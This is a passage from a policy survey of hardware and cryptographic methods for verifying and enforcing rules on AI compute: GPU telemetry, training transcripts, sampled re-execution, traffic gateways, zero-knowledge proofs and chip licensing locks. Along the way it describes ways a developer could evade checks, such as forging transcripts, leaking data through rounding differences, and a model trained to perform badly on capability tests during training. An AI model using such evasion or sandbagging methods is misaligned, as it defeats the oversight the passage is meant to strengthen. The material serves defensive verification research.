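*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) considers the case where a verifier can trust neither the chip nor the computer that contains it. The researchers sent easily checked calculations to the chip and timed its answers. The chip took longer to answer when it was also running a language model.

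Another of their tests checked what was in the chip's memory. They stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and asked at unpredictable times for a calculation that used it. If the data had moved to slower memory outside the chip, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. Running a model with 72 billion parameters forced some of the data out and caused an obvious delay. The test barely slowed the chip's other work, but it took up a lot of memory.

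These methods show whether a chip is busy and where its data are, but not whether it is training. The researchers tested them only alongside inference and gave no false-positive or false-negative rates. The methods might still help a regulator check whether chips that an operator has declared idle really are.

### Gaps in the evidence

The largest systems in these experiments had eight chips in a single machine, a tiny fraction of what a frontier run uses. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because their chips have to communicate so much, and the results from multi-chip experiments suggest this. But only the simulations covered a whole data centre.

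Mixed workloads are another gap. Rahman and Tajdari did not test services that handle many users at once, and they list no reinforcement learning among their runs. Reinforcement learning alternates between inference and training, so a classifier could classify the same run differently at different points. A site permitted to fine-tune small models raises a similar problem, because the verifier has to work out whether a training signal comes from the permitted job or a larger one.

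All the experiments used Nvidia chips, so the results may not hold for Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. Rahman and Tajdari's method worked on GPU models missing from their training data, which suggests it may work on future Nvidia chips, but those models all belonged to chip generations released since 2020.

More detailed measurements can also expose trade secrets. The nine built-in signals contain no model weights or training data, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals such as magnetic fields. A regulator that installed fast probes would have to limit what they recorded and who could see it. Slower meters would probably reveal less, and a regulator could combine their readings with other evidence, such as data from the network taps that *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*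 proposes for distinguishing inference from training.

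## Checking what a declared training run did

When a developer declares a training run, a regulator needs to know that the developer described it truthfully and that the chips did nothing else. Researchers call the party making the claims the prover and the party checking them the verifier. The prover might be a company that is regulated by its own government, or a country that has signed a treaty with another.

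A verifier has to check how long the declared work should have taken, as well as whether the developer did it. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Over 90 days, the developer has 900,000 chip-days to account for. If the declared jobs used 850,000 of them, the other 50,000 could have supplied about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the European threshold of 10²⁵. But if the developer overstated the time and those jobs took only 600,000 chip-days, the remaining 300,000 would have been enough for a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

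Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four checks:

- The declared models and outputs came about as the prover says.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
- The declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centres.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

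A prover that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the others does little to stop it.

### Fingerprints of a model in training

Most proposals for checking a training run rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover a large, unpredictable file from its hash, or find another file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give a verifier the hash now and keep the file secret, which cryptographers call a commitment. If the developer later produces the file, the verifier can hash it and confirm that nobody has altered it.

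Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, used commitments to design a monitoring scheme for large training runs. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses it, copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and records a hash of them.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). It gives the verifier hashes of all this.
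3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the recorded hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer identifies the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. The verifier re-executes a few segments of the run. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data for a set number of steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
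6. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier checks whether the run followed the rules, for instance on total compute, training data or test scores.

The pauses have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could briefly load a harmless model for each one. A single chip can expose a whole run because the weights in its memory result from all the training so far.

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s spreads a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. The run needs only 314 of those chips at full speed. Shavit calculates that if each chip records a hash every ten days on average, inspecting 771 chips a year gives a 90% chance of finding one that took part. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 inspections are enough.

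Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The estimate assumes that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year and that the world has computing power equal to 30 million H100s. The total was about 22 million at the end of 2025 and has probably approached or passed 30 million since then. The estimate is therefore still a reasonable guide, but only if the rest of the scheme works.

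Much of the rest of the scheme does not exist yet. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs, and the built-in software would have to find the weights among everything else in memory. Shavit also had no reliable way for a chip to recognise training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The classifiers tested since then might partly solve this problem.

The most serious weakness is that a developer might forge a transcript. Shavit adapted the re-execution step from proof of learning, a method for proving who trained a model. Other researchers have produced fake records that pass the original test. One defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't know which weights the chips will record. This is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because much of the data is generated during training.

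### How many records to check

Re-executing an entire run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier has to work from a random sample. The chance of finding at least one false record is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prover that falsifies 0.1% of its records. Each check of a randomly chosen record then has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 3,200 checks all find nothing is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the prover. This holds whether there are a million records or a trillion.

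| Share of records that are false | 1,000 checks | 3,200 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 27% | 63% |

At a site with 100,000 chips like those in the first example, 0.1% of a year's computing is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each record represents the same amount of computing, missing a violation smaller than that would matter little under a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

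The formula assumes that a false record always fails the check. If half of false records pass, the chance of detection with 3,200 checks falls from 96% to 80%. Honest records can also fail. If hardware faults cause 1 in 10,000 to fail, 3,200 checks of an honest prover have a 27% chance of finding at least one mismatch. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* warns that a cheating prover could blame such faults, while a verifier that treated every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. It proposes that both sides agree beforehand on how an investigation would proceed and how much the prover would have to disclose at each stage.

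Re-executing only a sample of a training run makes checking practical, but it still takes substantial compute. Suppose a developer divides a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 10,000 equal segments and falsifies 1% of them. Checking 300 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. This takes 3% of the original compute, or about a month at a facility with 1,000 chips.

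Researchers proposed several ways to keep and check such records in 2026. *Trusting What You Cannot See (2026)* divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering some of the model's layers for some of the training steps. The developer stores only the values at the edges of each block, and the verifier recomputes the inside of a few blocks. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this added 11 to 36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the records took up 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. The method is practical for auditing a fine-tuning service, but the extra time and storage would be hard to justify for every step of a frontier run.

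The records also need to form an unbroken sequence. *Training Witnesses* (2026) requires each record to commit to the weights before and after an update, so that the final weights in one record must match the starting weights in the next. A developer then can't insert extra training undetected between two honestly reported segments.

*SciCheck* (2026) combines re-execution of random segments with a statistical test of how the weights change during training. To build that test, the verifier first trains a reference model on its own data, which would be very expensive for a frontier-scale model. The method also does not cover the experiments that led to the declared run.

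### Six layers of evidence

A verifier doesn't have to rely on training records alone. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of the code and data they use | Depends on secure chips and suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
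| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total activity, and trusted computers re-execute samples | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on whether accomplices can lie convincingly |
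| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Each layer, if fully built, is meant to cover all four checks listed earlier. Someone who tampered with a chip's records would still have to explain its power use, and someone who ran a cable around a network tap would have to trust the technicians who installed the cable. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time.

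Real layers would share some weaknesses, so the combined figure would probably be lower. Network taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they collect, and a flaw in those computers could undermine both. Baker and colleagues describe the layers only as "largely independent".

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, and a frontier training run involves many staff who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, so they could identify plausible solutions but not establish how well those solutions would work together.

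### How soon a verifier could start

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. The countries would need to install specialised verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had verified, where they could analyse confidential records. Harack and colleagues are much less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, because of the political obstacles.

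Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart reach a similar view of the technology in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, finding that most of the methods they examined need years of research. But they put more weight on inspectors, and think countries could probably verify many agreements soon if they had the political will, because inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could count chips and install cameras to make sure that none left the site.

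Access helps more with some claims than with others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspector can confirm that 10,000 chips are present but still not know what they computed last month. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to verify that known chips are not doing a large training run.

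A realistic regime could therefore begin with inspections, interviews and whistleblower protection, and add re-execution later. The "few years" that Harack and colleagues allow should be counted from the start of a serious effort. By late 2026, much of the specialised hardware had not progressed beyond designs and small tests.

### A gateway for data-centre traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose one such piece of hardware, a gateway device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would record a hash of all the data entering or leaving, so that the prover could later have to explain any part of it. The data travel in small units called packets, and the device treats outgoing packets as follows:

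1. It overwrites any part of the packet's label that a sender could use to hide a message, such as an arbitrary identification number.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
3. It hashes their contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. A splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre between two others, gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives.

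The device needs random numbers to overwrite the labels, and neither side can be allowed to choose them. Each side therefore commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. Additional splitters let each side check the other's equipment. Each side has to trust only optical parts simple enough for both to inspect, not a processor that the other supplied.

The verifier can later pick hashes at random. For each one, the prover has to produce the original data and rerun its declared models to show that they generated that data.

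The complete device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries about 2,500 times as much. They note that other researchers and companies have already built equipment that performs the individual steps at data-centre speeds. They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a smaller sum for parts.

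The prover would also have to store the original data. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would take up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that the site sends every token separately, each with about 200 bytes of packaging, and compresses nothing.

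The design depends on three main assumptions:

- **No other way out.** Guards and sensors must rule out hidden cables, radio transmitters and signals sent through the power supply.
- **Complete records.** The prover must keep everything the device has hashed for as long as the agreement requires.
- **Mostly chatbot traffic.** The calculations are for a site that answers requests from outside customers.

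The last assumption limits what a regulator can learn about training from the device. The device monitors the outer connections, so a developer could still train a secret model inside the building, although getting the results out would be harder. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, monitoring training would require either a boundary around the entire training cluster or taps on its internal network, which carries far more data.

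### Results that change when someone repeats them

A developer might still smuggle information out inside a model's ordinary answers. Re-running a model honestly doesn't always give exactly the same result, and a verifier that accepts small differences gives the prover some freedom to choose its outputs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

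The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds the numbers from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds up to 1,001. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. In training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the differences grow. Re-executing short segments limits the growth, but the verifier still has to decide how much difference to accept.

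The problem may be largely solvable for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that repeated runs of unmodified software on several kinds of Nvidia chip matched to the last bit, as long as the type of chip, the software and the number of simultaneous requests stayed the same. The exceptions were a few models compressed into low-precision integers, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

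Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, and used it to reproduce a complete forward pass of a model with 4 billion parameters. A verifier could therefore check for an exact match without owning the same chips. The only extra number the prover would have to record is how many requests each forward pass processed together.

These experiments did not cover training, which adds a backward pass and constant communication between chips. Xia and colleagues cite earlier work on making training reproducible by controlling the same kind of hardware variation, so an exact check may be possible for training too. Someone still has to demonstrate it on a run using thousands of chips.

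### Protecting trade secrets

A training transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want, including the data, the settings and the weights. Hashing protects this information only if nobody can guess what was hashed. If the gateway device hashed each token of a chatbot's answer separately, a verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and use the matches to read the answer. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together, which makes guessing impractical.

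Re-execution is harder to protect because something has to process the real data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting a developer prove, without revealing the weights or data, that it carried out a computation correctly. The developer expresses the computation as a very long list of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The verifier can check the proof in seconds or less.

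However, producing the proof is very slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a simple form of fine-tuning takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. At that ratio, proving every step of a 90-day run on the same chips would take nearly 250 years. Proving even a random 0.1% of the steps would take as long as the run.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that the cost comes from current methods and is not inherent. In their design, the developer commits to the training plan before the run and to intermediate results during it, and the verifier observes traffic between machines. They estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months and add less than 10% to the cost of training. They also list 13 unsolved research and engineering problems, so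 the schedule is better read as a target than a forecast.

A correct proof can also mislead. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's declared size but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still passes. A developer could use the same method to declare a large job, run a small one, and use the spare chips for something else. A verifier therefore needs to check the actual amount of work separately, for instance with power measurements.

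A narrower proof may be enough for some rules, such as those about test results. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove a claim about a finished model, such as how well it performs on data the auditor chooses, without proving how training produced it. Xia and colleagues report that the main calculations for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds to prove on one chip. Such a proof would not reveal how much compute the developer used.

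*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* addresses the opposite claim, that a site did no frontier training. It identifies a property that inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have, and proposes ways to check for it without seeing confidential information. These checks would suit a rule that bans large training runs but allows inference.

### A computer both sides trust

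Until zero-knowledge proofs need much less computation, re-execution requires a facility that both sides trust. The verifier has to believe its results, and the prover has to be sure that it leaks nothing. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI chip is far more complicated, and an attacker could alter its materials during manufacture in ways almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

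The same paper proposes a way to avoid needing a shared chip. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply a small cluster, built from different hardware and software. All three clusters would sit inside the prover's data centre, connected to the outside only by a controlled link. They would receive the same data, rerun the same work and compare their answers, and a result would leave the facility only if the answers agreed.

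Each cluster would also keep its fast but less trustworthy AI chips separate from a simple, secure computer. The secure computer would send the chips the inputs but not the result the prover had claimed, so a compromised chip would have to do the calculation and could not just repeat the expected answer.

This arrangement replaces one very difficult problem with several that engineers may be able to solve. But it requires strict physical security, because the verifier's machines would handle the prover's secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The paper suggests that the whole facility might fit into three server racks. If each rack held 72 chips as fast as those in the earlier example, re-executing the 300 segments would take more than a year. Auditing large training runs promptly would require a larger facility or a smaller sample.

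The paper aims to keep the whole system's cost below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. It is a working draft that invites experts to find its mistakes. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun laboratory work on some parts of the system. It is testing network taps and has run early experiments on memory wiping, in which a verifier fills a machine's memory with random data to remove anything hidden there. The paper estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and wiping their solid-state drives hours.

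### Chips outside the system

None of these methods works on a chip the verifier doesn't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because a country could split a training run across many ordinary data centres. They suggest that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as about 5,000 chips.

Ten such sites could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days, if their chips matched those in the earlier examples and the connections between sites didn't slow them down. They would need 50,000 chips, roughly the number that Nvidia could not account for at Megaspeed. Even a perfect check of every declared run can therefore rule out secret training only above the size that missing and unmonitored chips could support. Shavit acknowledges this limit for older chips that lack the necessary security features.

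## Enforcing the rules through chips, licences and penalties

The table lists, from mildest to most severe, the main responses when checks show that a developer has broken the rules.

| Response | Who can use it | How soon it takes effect | What proof it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | A regulator or court | Often months or years | Evidence strong enough to survive an appeal |
| Refusal of an export licence | The exporting country's government | Before delivery | A judgement that the sale is risky |
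| Loss of cloud access | A compute provider, by its own choice or under a legal order | Within hours | Grounds under the contract or the order |
| Withheld chip licence | Whoever holds the licensing keys | When the current licence runs out, perhaps in days | Technically none |

A developer fined under an AI law keeps both the model and the chips, so fines work mainly by deterring the next breach. Refusing an export licence requires less proof than a fine because the government is only predicting what might happen. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule cites the risk of diversion and exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. Officials can therefore hold up a sale in Malaysia without showing that the buyer did anything wrong,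 but they can't use licensing to act on chips already delivered.

Cutting off a cloud customer stops the work, but a mistake could interrupt an honest company's training run. An alarm from a workload classifier is therefore not enough on its own to justify a cut-off.

A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to cut it off, but the authorities could order it to disconnect the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that outsiders could confirm this from the site's power draw, and possibly from thermal images. Disconnecting a whole site would also stop unrelated computing there, so the operator could instead unplug only the AI servers, with cameras or inspectors to confirm it. It is less clear who could give such an order on a large scale. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a US president could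 halt AI development at once, and under which legal powers.

None of these responses works against smuggled chips in a hidden data centre. To address this, researchers have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into or around a chip that report on or restrict its use.

### Thousands of small locks

A government can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place and disconnected from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops by default and runs only while it has recent permission. Thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, would each control a small but essential part of the chip. Each block would work as follows:

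1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is a licence that works only for that block and that request.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuitry.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
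5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a thief who unplugs a chip needs a new licence to use it. Old licences cannot be reused because the random numbers are 128 bits long. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

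A block might control addition, or a switch that routes data left or right. If even a few of the parts they control fail, the chip's results are wrong, so an attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. In computer security, by contrast, an attacker usually needs to find only one weakness.

The blocks would take up little space. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or nearly 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of 20 control mechanisms, Samar Ansari calls the budget for each block tight because protection against physical attacks requires extra circuitry. But even if each block were five times as large, together they would use only 2.5% of the number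 of transistors in an H100.

The allowance can also limit how much computation the chips perform in total. A chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10,000 such chips need 29 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the regulator matched allowances to FLOP and issued only 28 days' worth, the chips would stay below the threshold. But the blocks can't distinguish training from inference, so the limit would also apply to running a chatbot.

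Stealing the authoriser's secret key would be easier than attacking the blocks, and would let the thief issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. A powerful quantum computer might also forge signatures, so some blocks could use other methods, including one without cryptography. A block using that method would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, up to half of the secret would be exposed. To forge a new licence, an attacker would still have to guess about 25 of its 50 bits, which would take around 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year at one per second.

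### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG. It seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt data and sign statements about what the chip has done.

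Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their records, letting a developer prove, without revealing the exact figure, that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The processors could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a large run without a valid licence, or by testing the model during training and stopping the run if the model became too capable. But a developer could train a model to do badly on these tests, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

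If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign credible statements. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. It is self-contained, which is meant to prevent anyone from triggering it remotely.

New rules would arrive as software updates, and a chip that went without one for, say, three months would stop working. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of states could set the rules. This flexibility is FlexHEG's main advantage over the security blocks, which can only count and stop.

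But an attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats the whole system. Ansari also notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all the chip's data through a second processor would slow it down. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

### Counters already on the chip

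The cheapest of the three designs would adapt parts that chips already have. The H100 has performance counters that track its operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power use. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND to add logic that compares these counts with a maximum set by a licence. In a related RAND scheme, called offline licensing, a chip would run at 1% of its normal performance once its licence expired. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a similar way.

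However, engineers designed the counters for finding faults, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware. The H100 accepts only firmware with a valid signature, which makes tampering harder, but its security features don't protect against someone with physical access. Ansari therefore suggests adapted counters for domestic rules, where providers mostly cooperate, and sealed guarantee processors for checks between rival countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly recommends developing offline licensing, which could reduce risk sooner, alongside FlexHEG.

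### What is ready now

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some have versions in more than one category.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls, cutting off cloud customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
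| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype exists | Counting FLOP on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear route to building it | Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval |

The mechanisms a treaty would most need are mostly in the bottom two rows. A domestic regulator can rely on courts, cooperative cloud providers and the threat of fines. A country checking a rival has none of these, so it needs evidence that the rival can't falsify. Physical inspection is the main exception, since it is useful for treaties and ready today.

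The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not test results, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The research is also moving quickly. The review found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power draw, but the experiments on power cables and simulated data centres described earlier now provide some.

Specialists broadly agree on how much work remains. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on a workshop of researchers from several disciplines. They concluded that hardware-enabled mechanisms could report a run's compute, location and cluster layout, but need further research to be robust at scale.

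### Lead times and chips already sold

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would need another 4 years to become widespread. If the companies started in January 2027, the controls would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

The second delay comes from chips already in use. The world had computing power equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, and none of those chips contain Petrie's security blocks. At the sustained speed used above, about 8,000 H100s, less than 0.04% of that stock, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Dangerous training would therefore remain possible on old chips for years after new ones had an off-switch.

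Updating the old chips would help only partly. Petrie had earlier proposed, as the fastest option, an off-switch that uses the security hardware already in chips. But a sophisticated attack on a single weak point could defeat it, and someone running smuggled chips would have a strong reason to refuse the update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitted hardware. Someone would have to install it on each machine, so it would work best at known sites with cooperative owners.

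Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose registering AI chips that lack the mechanism and watching for stockpiles, while probably exempting consumer graphics cards. A long public timetable would make stockpiling more attractive, since buyers would know when the last unrestricted chips would go on sale. Governments could reduce stockpiling by starting the registry before they announce the requirement.

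### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

No one knows how to build a chip that a well-equipped state could never break into. Ansari argues that governance doesn't need one, and distinguishes three kinds of attacker:

- **Companies** avoiding costs or reports would mostly look for flaws in the software. Signed firmware and similar existing methods can deal with many of these.
- **Well-funded groups** outside government could disturb a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a licence, or work out secret keys from its power use.
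- **States** could edit a chip's circuits with a focused beam of ions, or have someone insert a weakness at the factory.

Editing circuits is slow because it has to be done one chip at a time. If a laboratory took a week per chip, 10,000 chips would take about 190 years. To deter companies and private groups, protection only has to make cheating cost more than complying. For states, Ansari recommends tamper-evident protection, which leaves detectable traces of interference even when it fails to prevent it. Inspectors could open a sample of chips to look for these traces, so a government that had signed a treaty would risk exposure if it tampered with its chips. Nuclear safeguards work on the same principle.

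A weakness inserted at the factory is more serious because it could affect every chip in a production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest detailed testing and imaging of perhaps 1 in 1,000 finished devices. If a batch contains 1,000 compromised devices, the sample has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. With 3,000, the chance is 95%.

Inspectors would almost certainly miss a single compromised device, and one may be enough to steal a model's weights. Even if an inspector later found the evidence, the thief would already have the model. Tamper-evidence also doesn't help with smuggled chips that inspectors never see. It is therefore a good standard for detecting large undeclared training runs at known sites, but protecting weights and locking stolen chips require stronger resistance to attack.

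### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia rejected the whole approach in August 2025. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems use them. The company also called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

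Petrie's design partly addresses this objection. A hacker who stole a licensing key could use it to unlock chips but not to shut them down. Shutting them down would require blocking the renewals or destroying every copy of the key. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places and issuing licences that last long enough for engineers to restore a broken connection. A rule could also cover only data-centre chips, exempting most scanners and radar systems.

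A long failure of the licensing service would stop the chips, just as an attack would. Longer licences reduce this danger but slow enforcement. A developer that broke the rules just after renewing a 90-day licence could perform another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips before they stopped, compared with 10²⁴ under a three-day licence. Nvidia is therefore right that a shut-off feature adds a way for critical systems to fail, though careful design could make such failures rare. The risk is easier to justify for chips in very large clusters than for chips in general.

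Nvidia has since accepted a milder form of control. Its November 2026 announcement presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify where their chips are, and does not mention disabling them. Nvidia therefore now disagrees with supporters of hardware controls mainly about shut-off features.

### Who would hold the keys

The table at the start of this section lists the proof needed to withhold a chip licence as "technically none". The chip stops working unless the authoriser renews its licence, so an authoriser could disable a political opponent's data centre by not renewing. Any protection against this would have to come from the law or from dividing the keys among several parties.

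Suppose five governments each hold a key for signing chip licences. If every licence needs all five signatures, any one government can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If a licence needs only one, a friendly government or a stolen key can keep a violator's chips running. If it needs three, the chips stop only when three governments refuse. Petrie and colleagues also propose a list of permitted work that no later rule could block. These protections are sensible, but Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs and no agreement on what to do when a signatory fails to respond.

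Foreign buyers also worry that AI chips, most of which American companies design, could contain backdoors or shut-off features. *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs* (Kicevski, 2025) reports that China's summons of Nvidia in July 2025 concerned the H20 chip. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the company's statement soon afterwards. He had previously worked on cybersecurity for the US government, according to *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025). The suspicion alone caused the company trouble, so an acknowledged shut-off feature would probably drive more buyers towards Huawei.

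Some allies are wary too. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) quotes a French government commission that said President Biden's executive order on AI would reinforce "American dominance".

Aarne and Petrie accept that such distrust can be reasonable. They note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Publishing the design would help, but subtle flaws can survive public review, especially in physical defences.

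They therefore suggest that rival blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Either bloc could then trust the device without trusting the other's processor, and a third country would need to believe only that the two blocs were not colluding. The duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. This is a good solution for a treaty that the United States and China both want, but it doesn't help a buyer in Brazil or Malaysia who is offered a chip that only Washington can license.

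### Limits under the US Constitution

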